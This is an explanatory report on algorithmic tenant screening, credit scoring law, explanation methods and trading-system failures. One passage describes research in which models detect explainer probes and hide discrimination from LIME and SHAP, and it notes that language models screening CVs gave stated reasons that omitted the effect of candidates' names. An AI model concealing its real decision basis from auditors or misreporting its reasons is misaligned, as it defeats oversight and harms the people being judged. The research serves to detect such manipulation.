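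These figures cover all consumers, but the plaintiffs wanted to represent people with vouchers. Voucher holders of every race have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit among them may be considerably smaller. Metropolitan similarly objected that national figures are no evidence about the people who applied to its buildings. At this early stage, Kelley thought the figures were enough to make the claim plausible. She also did not fault the plaintiffs for being unable to say how much weight the formula gave to credit, because SafeRent kept that secret.

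The judge also allowed the claims under Massachusetts discrimination law, because that law extends to those who aid or abet a violation. One of these claims concerned discrimination against people who use vouchers. The validity complaint fits this claim better than it fits the race claims, because this claim requires comparing only voucher holders with other renters.

Kelley dismissed the claims brought against SafeRent under Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection statute. A practice generally has to be egregious to count as "unfair" under that statute, and the plaintiffs had not alleged facts suggesting that SafeRent acted unscrupulously in creating and selling the score.

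### The settlement

SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, and Kelley gave final approval on 20 November 2024. For five years the company may not issue scores for applicants who use vouchers, and an outside body must validate any new score for them. The validation term requires evidence that was missing from the start. It also makes SafeRent pay for the study, which a rejected renter would otherwise have had to pay experts to do in court.

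The case settled without a court ruling on whether the score predicted losses among voucher holders or broke the law. Kelley certified the class in April 2024 for settlement purposes only, according to NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*. Even without a score, a landlord can still read the same credit file and refuse the applicant over the same debts.

### A criminal record that the leasing staff could not see

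SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, had been defending another product, CrimSAFE, in a Connecticut case since 2018. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), describes how CrimSAFE worked. The landlord chose which offences mattered, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE then searched for matching records.

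In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building so that her son Mikhail could live with her. An accident had left him severely disabled and unable to care for himself. CrimSAFE returned the words "Record(s) Found", and the manager, WinnResidential, refused him. Senior managers could see what the record was, but they had switched off access for on-site leasing staff because they worried that commissions might influence decisions. The report also included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, but the leasing agent simply told Arroyo that her son's application had failed.

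In December she learned that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there had withdrawn by April 2017. Even an accurate record of that charge was poor evidence of how a man in Mikhail's condition would behave as a tenant. WinnResidential told the state's human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The company let him move in in June 2017, 14 months after refusing him, and settled with Arroyo.

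Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center also sued CoreLogic. After a ten-day trial, Bryant (2023) rejected the housing claims in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* on 20 July 2023, six days before Kelley let similar claims proceed against the same company. Law360 (2023) reported that the federal government told the appeals court that rejecting these claims was an error, because a screening company can violate the Act without making the final decision.

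On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Act excludes no type of company, but still ruled for CoreLogic. It held that the plaintiff must show a direct link between the defendant's conduct and the loss of the home. CoreLogic had only supplied the tool, while WinnResidential had chosen which records counted, hidden the details from its staff and made the decision. The court also held that the Fair Housing Center could not sue, because an organisation doesn't suffer a legal injury merely by spending money to oppose a practice. That makes it harder for such groups to bring cases, although they are often better placed than a single applicant to notice a pattern.

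The two rulings are compatible, partly because Kelley assumed that the alleged facts were true, while the Connecticut judge had heard the evidence. The products also differed in who supplied the criterion, which decided Judge Lin's spreadsheet example in the Workday case. CrimSAFE applied the landlord's list of offences, whereas the SafeRent Score used SafeRent's own formula and the landlord only chose a cut-off before any applications arrived. If nobody reviews the result, the score is the last step before the refusal, which seems direct enough even for the Second Circuit. SafeRent could answer that Metropolitan chose not to hear appeals. The Massachusetts court isn't bound by the Second Circuit, and the case settled before the court had to consider the question.

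The Connecticut ruling gives vendors a reason to offer landlords more settings and to add a message telling them to check the results, since those features helped CoreLogic in court. The features did not help Mikhail Arroyo, because the person who received the message could not act on it.

### Records that belong to someone else

The charge in the Arroyo case was Mikhail's own, but screening companies also attach records to the wrong person, usually because they match on too little information. Suppose a national database holds criminal records for 500 other people who share an applicant's name, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years. A search by name alone returns all 500, and adding the year of birth narrows that to about ten. With the full date of birth, the chance of any false match falls to about 1 in 37. But many court records lack a full date of birth, and a company that discards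 every uncertain match will miss some genuine ones. People with common names get most of the false matches.

In 2018 RealPage, another tenant-screening company, paid $3 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that its loose matching had put other people's criminal records in applicants' reports.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers tenant reports as well as credit reports. It requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", so a mistake breaks the law only if the company was careless about preventing it. A landlord who refuses someone because of a report must tell her so, name the company that supplied it, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If she disputes something, the company must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify, but most landlords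 will not hold a flat empty for that long. The landlord also does not have to give her specific reasons, as a lender must when refusing credit.

Getting the file can be difficult too. CoreLogic first told Carmen Arroyo that she needed a power of attorney from her son Mikhail, who lacked the capacity to grant one. Months later it agreed to accept the court certificate showing that she was his conservator, but only if the copy had the court's seal, and hers did not. The trial judge awarded Mikhail $4,000 for the period when CoreLogic was demanding the power of attorney. The Second Circuit reversed the award because Arroyo never sent a valid copy of the certificate, even after CoreLogic explained what it needed. The court accepted, however, that seeing the file earlier would have let her deal with the charge sooner.

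None of these duties would have helped Mary Louis much. She complained that SafeRent based her score on debts that may not predict what it is meant to measure. The right to dispute a report covers only wrong or incomplete information, so it does not cover an invalid score based on accurate information.

### Where the federal housing rules stand

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) first issued a disparate-impact rule in 2013, with three steps much like those in employment law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. HUD issued a revised rule in 2020, but a court blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In a notice of 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the rule and leave disparate impact to the courts, in line with the 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability.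 No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the rule restored in 2023 seems to remain in force.

HUD maintains that deleting its rule would not affect anyone's rights. That is largely true of the right to sue, which rests on the Act and the 2015 decision. But the Second Circuit took its three steps from the rule, and it noted that other appeals courts have read the 2015 decision as requiring stricter proof of causation. Without the rule, the outcome of a case like Louis's may depend more on where the renter lives.

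The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for landlords, reports that HUD has already revoked other guidance documents as inconsistent with the text of the Act. In November 2025, HUD also substantially changed the procedure for criminal screening in public and subsidised housing.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and other fields, according to NFHA (2026), a national fair housing group. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to overturn them. In its complaint, summarised in the National Law Review's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule*, the association objects that a challenger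 need not show any disparity among a company's own applicants. Metropolitan said such evidence was missing from Louis's case, and renters can rarely get it without a court order.

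## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

American lenders, unlike Mary Louis's landlord, must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. People in the European Union can also demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, but courts had to settle, in two cases, which companies must provide one and what it must contain.

### When a score is itself the decision

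A German woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders who buy its scores make the actual decisions. In 2020 the Hesse state data protection authority rejected her complaint.

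Her appeal depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank makes a decision, OQ gets no explanation from anyone, because the bank cannot explain how SCHUFA calculated her score and SCHUFA does not have to. Louis was in a similar position when SafeRent and her landlord each denied responsibility for refusing her.

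The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that an agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse applicants whose scores are too low. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects her interests. She must also be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring qualified, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

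The Court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. If a bank refuses 980 of the 1,000 applicants who score below its threshold, the score clearly determines the outcome. If loan officers read the files and approve 400 of them, the bank has a fair argument that its officers decide, although the score may still have led them to refuse many of the other 600. A lender can therefore weaken its customers' right to an explanation by adding human review.

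### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the logic was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told CK enough. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had shown her a score. The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

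CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said the company should give CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

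In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this duty. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the score the company showed her differed from the one behind the refusal, it must explain that too.

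A company that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The judgment deals fairly well with two of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy and the customer's lack of expertise. It helps less with models so complex that the company itself struggles to explain a particular result.

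The ruling came more than five years after CK won her case in the federal court. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so the right to an explanation will depend heavily on whether data protection authorities enforce it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which opposes the change, describes it as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The member states seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change. The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance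 but raise privacy concerns*, so the present Article 22 still applies.

The same package could also narrow the right of access, which OQ and CK both relied on. In 2023 drivers for Uber and Ola used that right to make the companies disclose personal data and information about some of their automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a trade union institute's study of how four such workplace cases would have turned out under the Commission's proposal. The institute concluded that employers would have broader grounds to refuse requests, for example by arguing that a worker only wanted evidence for a dispute. The grounds in the Council's version look narrower. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate that the requester had an abusive intention, for example because they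 sent many similar requests solely to harm the company.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons, or at least tell them that they can ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the rules explicitly bar a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or software made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding human review. The duty covers only credit, whereas the European right can also cover jobs and other significant decisions.

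The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, explains them in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason because its connection with repayment is unclear, so it must list "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason. It need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

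In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) told lenders that this duty applies even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using artificial intelligence could not pick reasons from a sample form if none of them was accurate. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) quotes the agency as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final", though agency staff may not enforce or rely on the documents during the review. Lenders' legal duty has not changed, because the commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models.

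The rules on discrimination have changed much more. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise it (*12 CFR Part 1002*). It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Fair housing groups and two companies have sued. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs point out that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026). Mortgage applicants can therefore use that law, but it does not cover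 credit cards.

A letter explaining why a lender refused credit would rarely reveal a disparity between groups. It may correctly give "length of credit history" as the reason, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether that factor excludes recent immigrants far more often than other people.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, a table of the points applicants get for each factor. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone with at least 100, and Lena has 85.

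| Factor | Lena's record | Her points | Maximum | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years | One | 35 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Share of card limit used | 80% | 10 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | Two years | 10 | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| Recent credit applications | One | 30 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Total | | 85 | 180 | 130 | 102 |

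The lender could tell Lena how many points she lost on each factor. She lost 40 on card use, 30 on credit history and 25 on missed payments, which add up to the full 95 points between her score and the maximum. This explanation is exact because the scorecard only adds up the points for each factor.

Even so, the lender has to choose what to compare her with. Under the American commentary, it may use the average for all applicants or the average for those at or slightly above the pass mark. Lena's biggest shortfall is card use (25 points), followed by credit history (16), when she is compared with all applicants, but credit history (14), followed by card use (10), when she is compared with those who narrowly passed. Both comparisons are accurate and lawful, so the reason listed first depends on which one the lender chooses.

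Alternatively, the lender could tell her the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such "counterfactual" explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing its model. The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case is similar. If this scorecard gives 30 points for using between 30% and 70% of a card limit, Lena would have passed with 105 points by paying her balance down to 70% of the limit. If it gives 25 points for a credit history of three to ten years, she would also have passed, with exactly 100, by having one more year of history. The longer history would change her score less, but paying down the card may be much quicker. Somebody has to decide which change counts as the smallest, and the answer depends on how much money and time Lena has.

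A Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the difference between Lena's score and the average score among the factors. Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share out what a group of players earns together. For factor i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, the sum covers every set S of factors that excludes i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the factors in S keep Lena's values and the others take the values of randomly chosen applicants. The result is the average change in the score when factor i switches from a random applicant's value to Lena's, taken over random applicants and every order in which the factors can be switched one at a time.

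On a scorecard, the order of switching makes no difference. Switching card use always moves the score by 10 − 35 = −25 points on average, so its Shapley value is −25. The other values are −16 for credit history, −10 for missed payments and +6 for recent applications. The four values add up to −45, the difference between Lena's 85 points and the average of 130. The American comparison with all applicants gives the same figures, so the newer method adds nothing for a simple scorecard.

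In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. One model might deduct 40 points only if an applicant both uses over 70% of her card limit and has under three years of credit history. Another might deduct the same 40 points if she has either problem or both. Lena has both. When she is compared with a single applicant who has neither, her card use and credit history each get a Shapley value of −20 under both models. But under the first model she would recover all 40 points by fixing either problem, and under the second she would recover nothing until she had fixed both. The Shapley values are correct by their own definition, but Lena cannot tell from them whether fixing one problem would help.

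A search for the smallest change would distinguish these two models. But it can mislead when a complex model reverses its decision within a small, isolated range. Such a model might approve Lena if she were using 69% of her card limit but refuse her at 60%, perhaps because of a few unusual borrowers in its training data. The lender could truthfully tell her that 69% would have been enough, and she could be refused again because she paid off more than that.

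### Manipulated and conflicting explanations

Thirty factors can form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. SHAP, a popular program, does this by feeding the model many altered versions of the applicant's file. LIME, another popular program, also uses altered files and fits a simple model to the results.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest company could manipulate the explanations these two methods produce by testing a model on altered versions of an applicant's file. The altered files often contain combinations of values that no real applicant has, so software can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models that discriminated on real people's files and switched to a harmless rule when a file looked artificial. On German credit data, one model judged real applicants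 by gender alone, but the explanations could point to an innocent factor instead. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. The study is not evidence that any lender has done this.

Other researchers have since developed ways to detect these attacks, including those in Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). But *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by some of the original team, showed that smallest-change explanations can also be manipulated. The models in that paper seemed to require equally large changes from two groups, but a slight alteration to the file could give members of one group a much easier route to approval. An auditor who relies on the explanations alone could miss both kinds of manipulation, so she would do better to examine the model itself and its decisions on real files.

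Methods for explaining a model's decisions often disagree, which is a problem even for honest lenders. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on the same models. The methods often differed on which factors mattered most, and sometimes on whether a factor counted for or against a person. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts, and many had no principled way to resolve them. Some used the method they liked best.

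Part of this disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general version of the problem with Lena's two models. For sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in one factor would raise the score. The paper recommends choosing a precise question and then testing the model directly. A lender that wants to tell Lena whether paying down her card would help should therefore run her file again with several lower balances. Asking a language model to write out its reasons is no substitute for such a test, since the reasons given by the models that screened CVs left out the effect of the candidate's name.

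American lenders have to turn these results into a short list of reasons. They can choose their method under the commentary, but both of its examples rely on each factor having its own score, as in a scorecard. Complex models often don't have such scores. Two lenders with the same model and applicant could therefore send different letters, each believing its own to be accurate.

### Models simple enough to read

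In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that lenders and courts should use models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always matched an opaque model would make the model unnecessary, because the explanation could be used to make the decisions. If the explanation matched only 90% of the time, an applicant could not tell whether it was wrong in her case.

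This is a strong argument against explaining a complex model with a simpler imitation of it, but a weaker one against explaining a single decision. If the lender reruns Lena's file with a lower card balance and the model approves her, that result is true, even though it would be useless for deciding anyone else's application.

Readable models also help developers find mistakes. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous. A developer could see the error in the model and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same data could have made the same error without anyone noticing.

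Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful data, such as credit files. She did not claim this for raw images or sound. Her team tested the claim in 2018, when the scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models of home-equity loans. The team instead submitted a readable model, which predicted about as well as the opaque models they had tried.

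Later comparisons mostly support Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common methods on 20 datasets. An additive model works like a scorecard, except that it can use a smooth curve for each factor instead of a few bands of points. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, ranked the best-known modern additive model below the leading opaque methods, though well above ordinary linear models. TabPFN (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, clearly beat older methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Opaque methods have improved since Rudin wrote, so a lender cannot assume that a readable model will match their accuracy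 on its own data.

A ranking also does not show whether the gap between models matters. If an opaque model cut defaults from 5% to 4.8% of 100,000 loans a year, 200 fewer borrowers would default. If each default costs the lender $5,000, it would save $1 million a year. Some lenders would reasonably want that, but others would gain far less or nothing. The sensible policy is to build a good readable model first and require anyone who prefers an opaque one to show how much it improves decisions on the lender's own applicants.

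A readable model helps customers only if the company lets them read it. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score with 12 criteria whose points customers can add up themselves, which suggests that the secrecy OQ encountered was not essential to SCHUFA's business. An additive model with 200 curves may still be too large for most borrowers to understand, even if an engineer can read it.

### Whether reliability can replace explanation

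The philosopher Alex John London thinks that people demand explanations too readily. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers still understand little about how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs helped. Medicine has also produced many treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system mainly by carefully testing its accuracy in the specific use they intend, and that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate diagnosis.

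His argument works less well for credit. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, but a lender's evidence that its model is reliable comes mostly from the people it approved (the selective labels problem). Also, doctors and patients both want the right diagnosis, whereas a lender can profit from a model that wrongly refuses many good applicants as long as few approved applicants default.

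Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives a reason to want explanations even from reliable systems. She argues that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules in advance to plan how to get what they want, and they need to know afterwards how an institution applied those rules so that they can challenge mistakes. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and is right about 95% of them. The 500 people it wrongly refused can't use that figure to show that the lender was wrong about them. But if the lender tells one of them that it refused her because she missed a payment, and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute.

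London could reply that explaining credit scores can make them less accurate for everyone, because some borrowers who know that the score depends on card balances will pay off their cards just before applying and run the balances up again afterwards. This is a serious objection to publishing factors that people can easily fake. It is much weaker for missed payments or total debt, because the easiest way to improve those is to become a safer borrower.

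Vredenburgh's two purposes, contesting and planning, also call for different explanations. To contest a refusal, Lena needs to know which factors counted and what data the lender had on each. An American letter of reasons lists at least the factors. To plan, she needs to know what would have been enough for approval, which the letter doesn't have to include. The Court of Justice suggested describing how different data would change the result, which is better for planning if the lender tests changes she could realistically make.

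Neither kind of explanation would tell Lena whether the factors are valid predictors, which is what Mary Louis disputed about her own score.

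## Automated trading: backtests, faulty releases and lawsuits

A trading firm can check its predictions much sooner than Lena's lender can. Software that buys a share at 10:00 and sells it at 10:05 has made a profit or a loss by 10:05. The selective labels problem also largely disappears, because exchanges record the prices of shares the firm did not buy, and the firm can use them to estimate what a rejected trade would have earned. It can also test a new strategy on decades of old prices, which traders call backtesting. Backtests still mislead people, mainly because a firm can run as many as it likes and keep the best one.

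### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats a safe investment by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), a researcher would need 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that such a result was not noise.

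It takes that long because luck has a large effect on the measured ratio. Over T years, a worthless strategy's measured annual ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√T. A ratio of SR is therefore SR × √T standard deviations above zero, and 99.9% confidence requires about 3.29 standard deviations. Trading results can confirm a strategy quickly only if its profits are extremely steady. At a ratio of 5, which only very fast strategies are likely to reach, the same confidence takes about five months.

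Now suppose a researcher backtests N strategies that are all worthless. Their measured ratios will scatter around zero, and one of them will be the highest. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use a formula for how high it should be, in standard deviations:

(1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard bell curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577. For 1,000 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, so the expected best is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26. Dividing by √T turns this into an annual Sharpe ratio.

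| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

A researcher who tries 1,000 useless strategies should expect the best one to have a ratio close to 1.5 over five years, a result that would delight many investors. The last row is also realistic, since a program with three settings and 100 possible values for each has a million versions. Choosing a version that fits past data by luck is called backtest overfitting. The same thing can happen to a vendor that tries 1,000 scoring formulas on one employer's past hires.

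### Counting the attempts

The researcher can correct for this by counting the attempts and requiring a better result the more there were. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) covers the related question of how long a backtest has to be. By the formula above, the best of 45 worthless strategies tested on five years of data has an expected ratio of 1. With 1,000 such strategies, the researcher needs more than ten years of data to keep the expected best ratio down to 1.

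Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio turns the count into a level of confidence:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4)]

In this formula, SR is the measured ratio per day, T is now the number of days, and SR₀ is the best daily ratio expected from luck alone after that many attempts. Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness s is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is above 3 if extreme days are more common than on a bell curve. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both lower the confidence in a strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot.

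For a strategy with an annual ratio of 1.5 over five years and normally distributed returns, the confidence is above 99.9% if it was the only one the researcher tried. With the same record, the confidence falls to 96% if the strategy was the best of ten, 79% if it was the best of 100, and 54% if it was the best of 1,000.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) kept a ledger of everything tried during the research, and had recorded 545 trials by the time it evaluated its planned strategies on 139 days of data. With that many trials, the best would be expected to reach a daily return-to-risk ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year, by luck alone. None of the planned strategies came close. Few firms publish such a ledger, so an investor shown one excellent backtest usually can't tell how many bad ones the firm threw away. Even the firm may struggle to count its attempts, because 1,000 slight variations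 on one idea amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

Harvey (2013) proposed a method for reducing the reported ratio to allow for the number of tests. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains that the reduction should not be a fixed percentage, since high ratios are less likely to be flukes. One simple method takes the probability of getting the result by chance and multiplies it by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and five years of data, this reduces a ratio of 1.5 to about 0.1, but a ratio of 3 only to about 2.5.

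A researcher can also hold back the most recent year of prices and test the chosen strategy on it, but this works only once. If she tests 20 worthless strategies on that year and picks the best, she has run another search, and the winner will have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. Backtesting software can also cause errors. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that different programs can give materially different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy, even after it has passed every correction for multiple attempts.

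Trading live with a small amount of money is the best test, because nobody can have fitted the strategy to prices that did not exist yet. It also includes real fees and delays. But small trades hardly move prices, so a strategy that does well with $100,000 may not do well with $100 million. Luck also affects short trials. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 will earn less than a safe investment in about a third of two-month periods.

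### An investor's quarrel over K1

Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, had a dispute with the investment firm Tyndaris over a fund run by an AI system called K1. According to a 2019 Bloomberg account, Tyndaris had shown him simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns. He let K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own and the rest borrowed. K1 began trading in late 2017 and lost more than $20 million in one day the following February. Li then withdrew.

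Tyndaris sued Li's company, VWM, in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Tyndaris replied that it had never guaranteed a profit. The case reportedly settled before trial, so the court did not rule on what a seller must tell an investor about a trading system that neither can fully explain.

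The loss that ended the relationship is weak evidence against K1. It was 0.8% of the money under management, an ordinary bad day for a portfolio of shares, but 8% of Li's own stake because he had borrowed so much. A few months of profits would also have been weak evidence that K1 worked. The simulations mattered more and were easier to investigate. A court could have compared what Tyndaris told Li with the development records of, for example, how many versions the developers had tried and which data they had held back for testing, without understanding how K1 chose trades.

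### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because someone had installed new software on seven servers instead of eight. The loss had nothing to do with prediction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

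The servers ran a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight's new code for a stock exchange programme reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

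When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. A backtest that assumes the firm's orders do not affect prices would miss such effects.

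Knight had a chance to prevent this, because from about 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the firm merged with a rival in July 2013.

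### Why people supervise limits instead of orders

Reviewing each of Knight's 4 million trades for five seconds would have taken one person about 5,500 hours. The reviewer would probably have approved most of them, because many of the orders would have looked normal. The mistake showed only in the totals, with 212 orders going into the router and millions coming out. Laws on hiring and lending often rely on a person reviewing a single decision, but in fast trading that person would be too slow and would be checking individual orders instead of totals.

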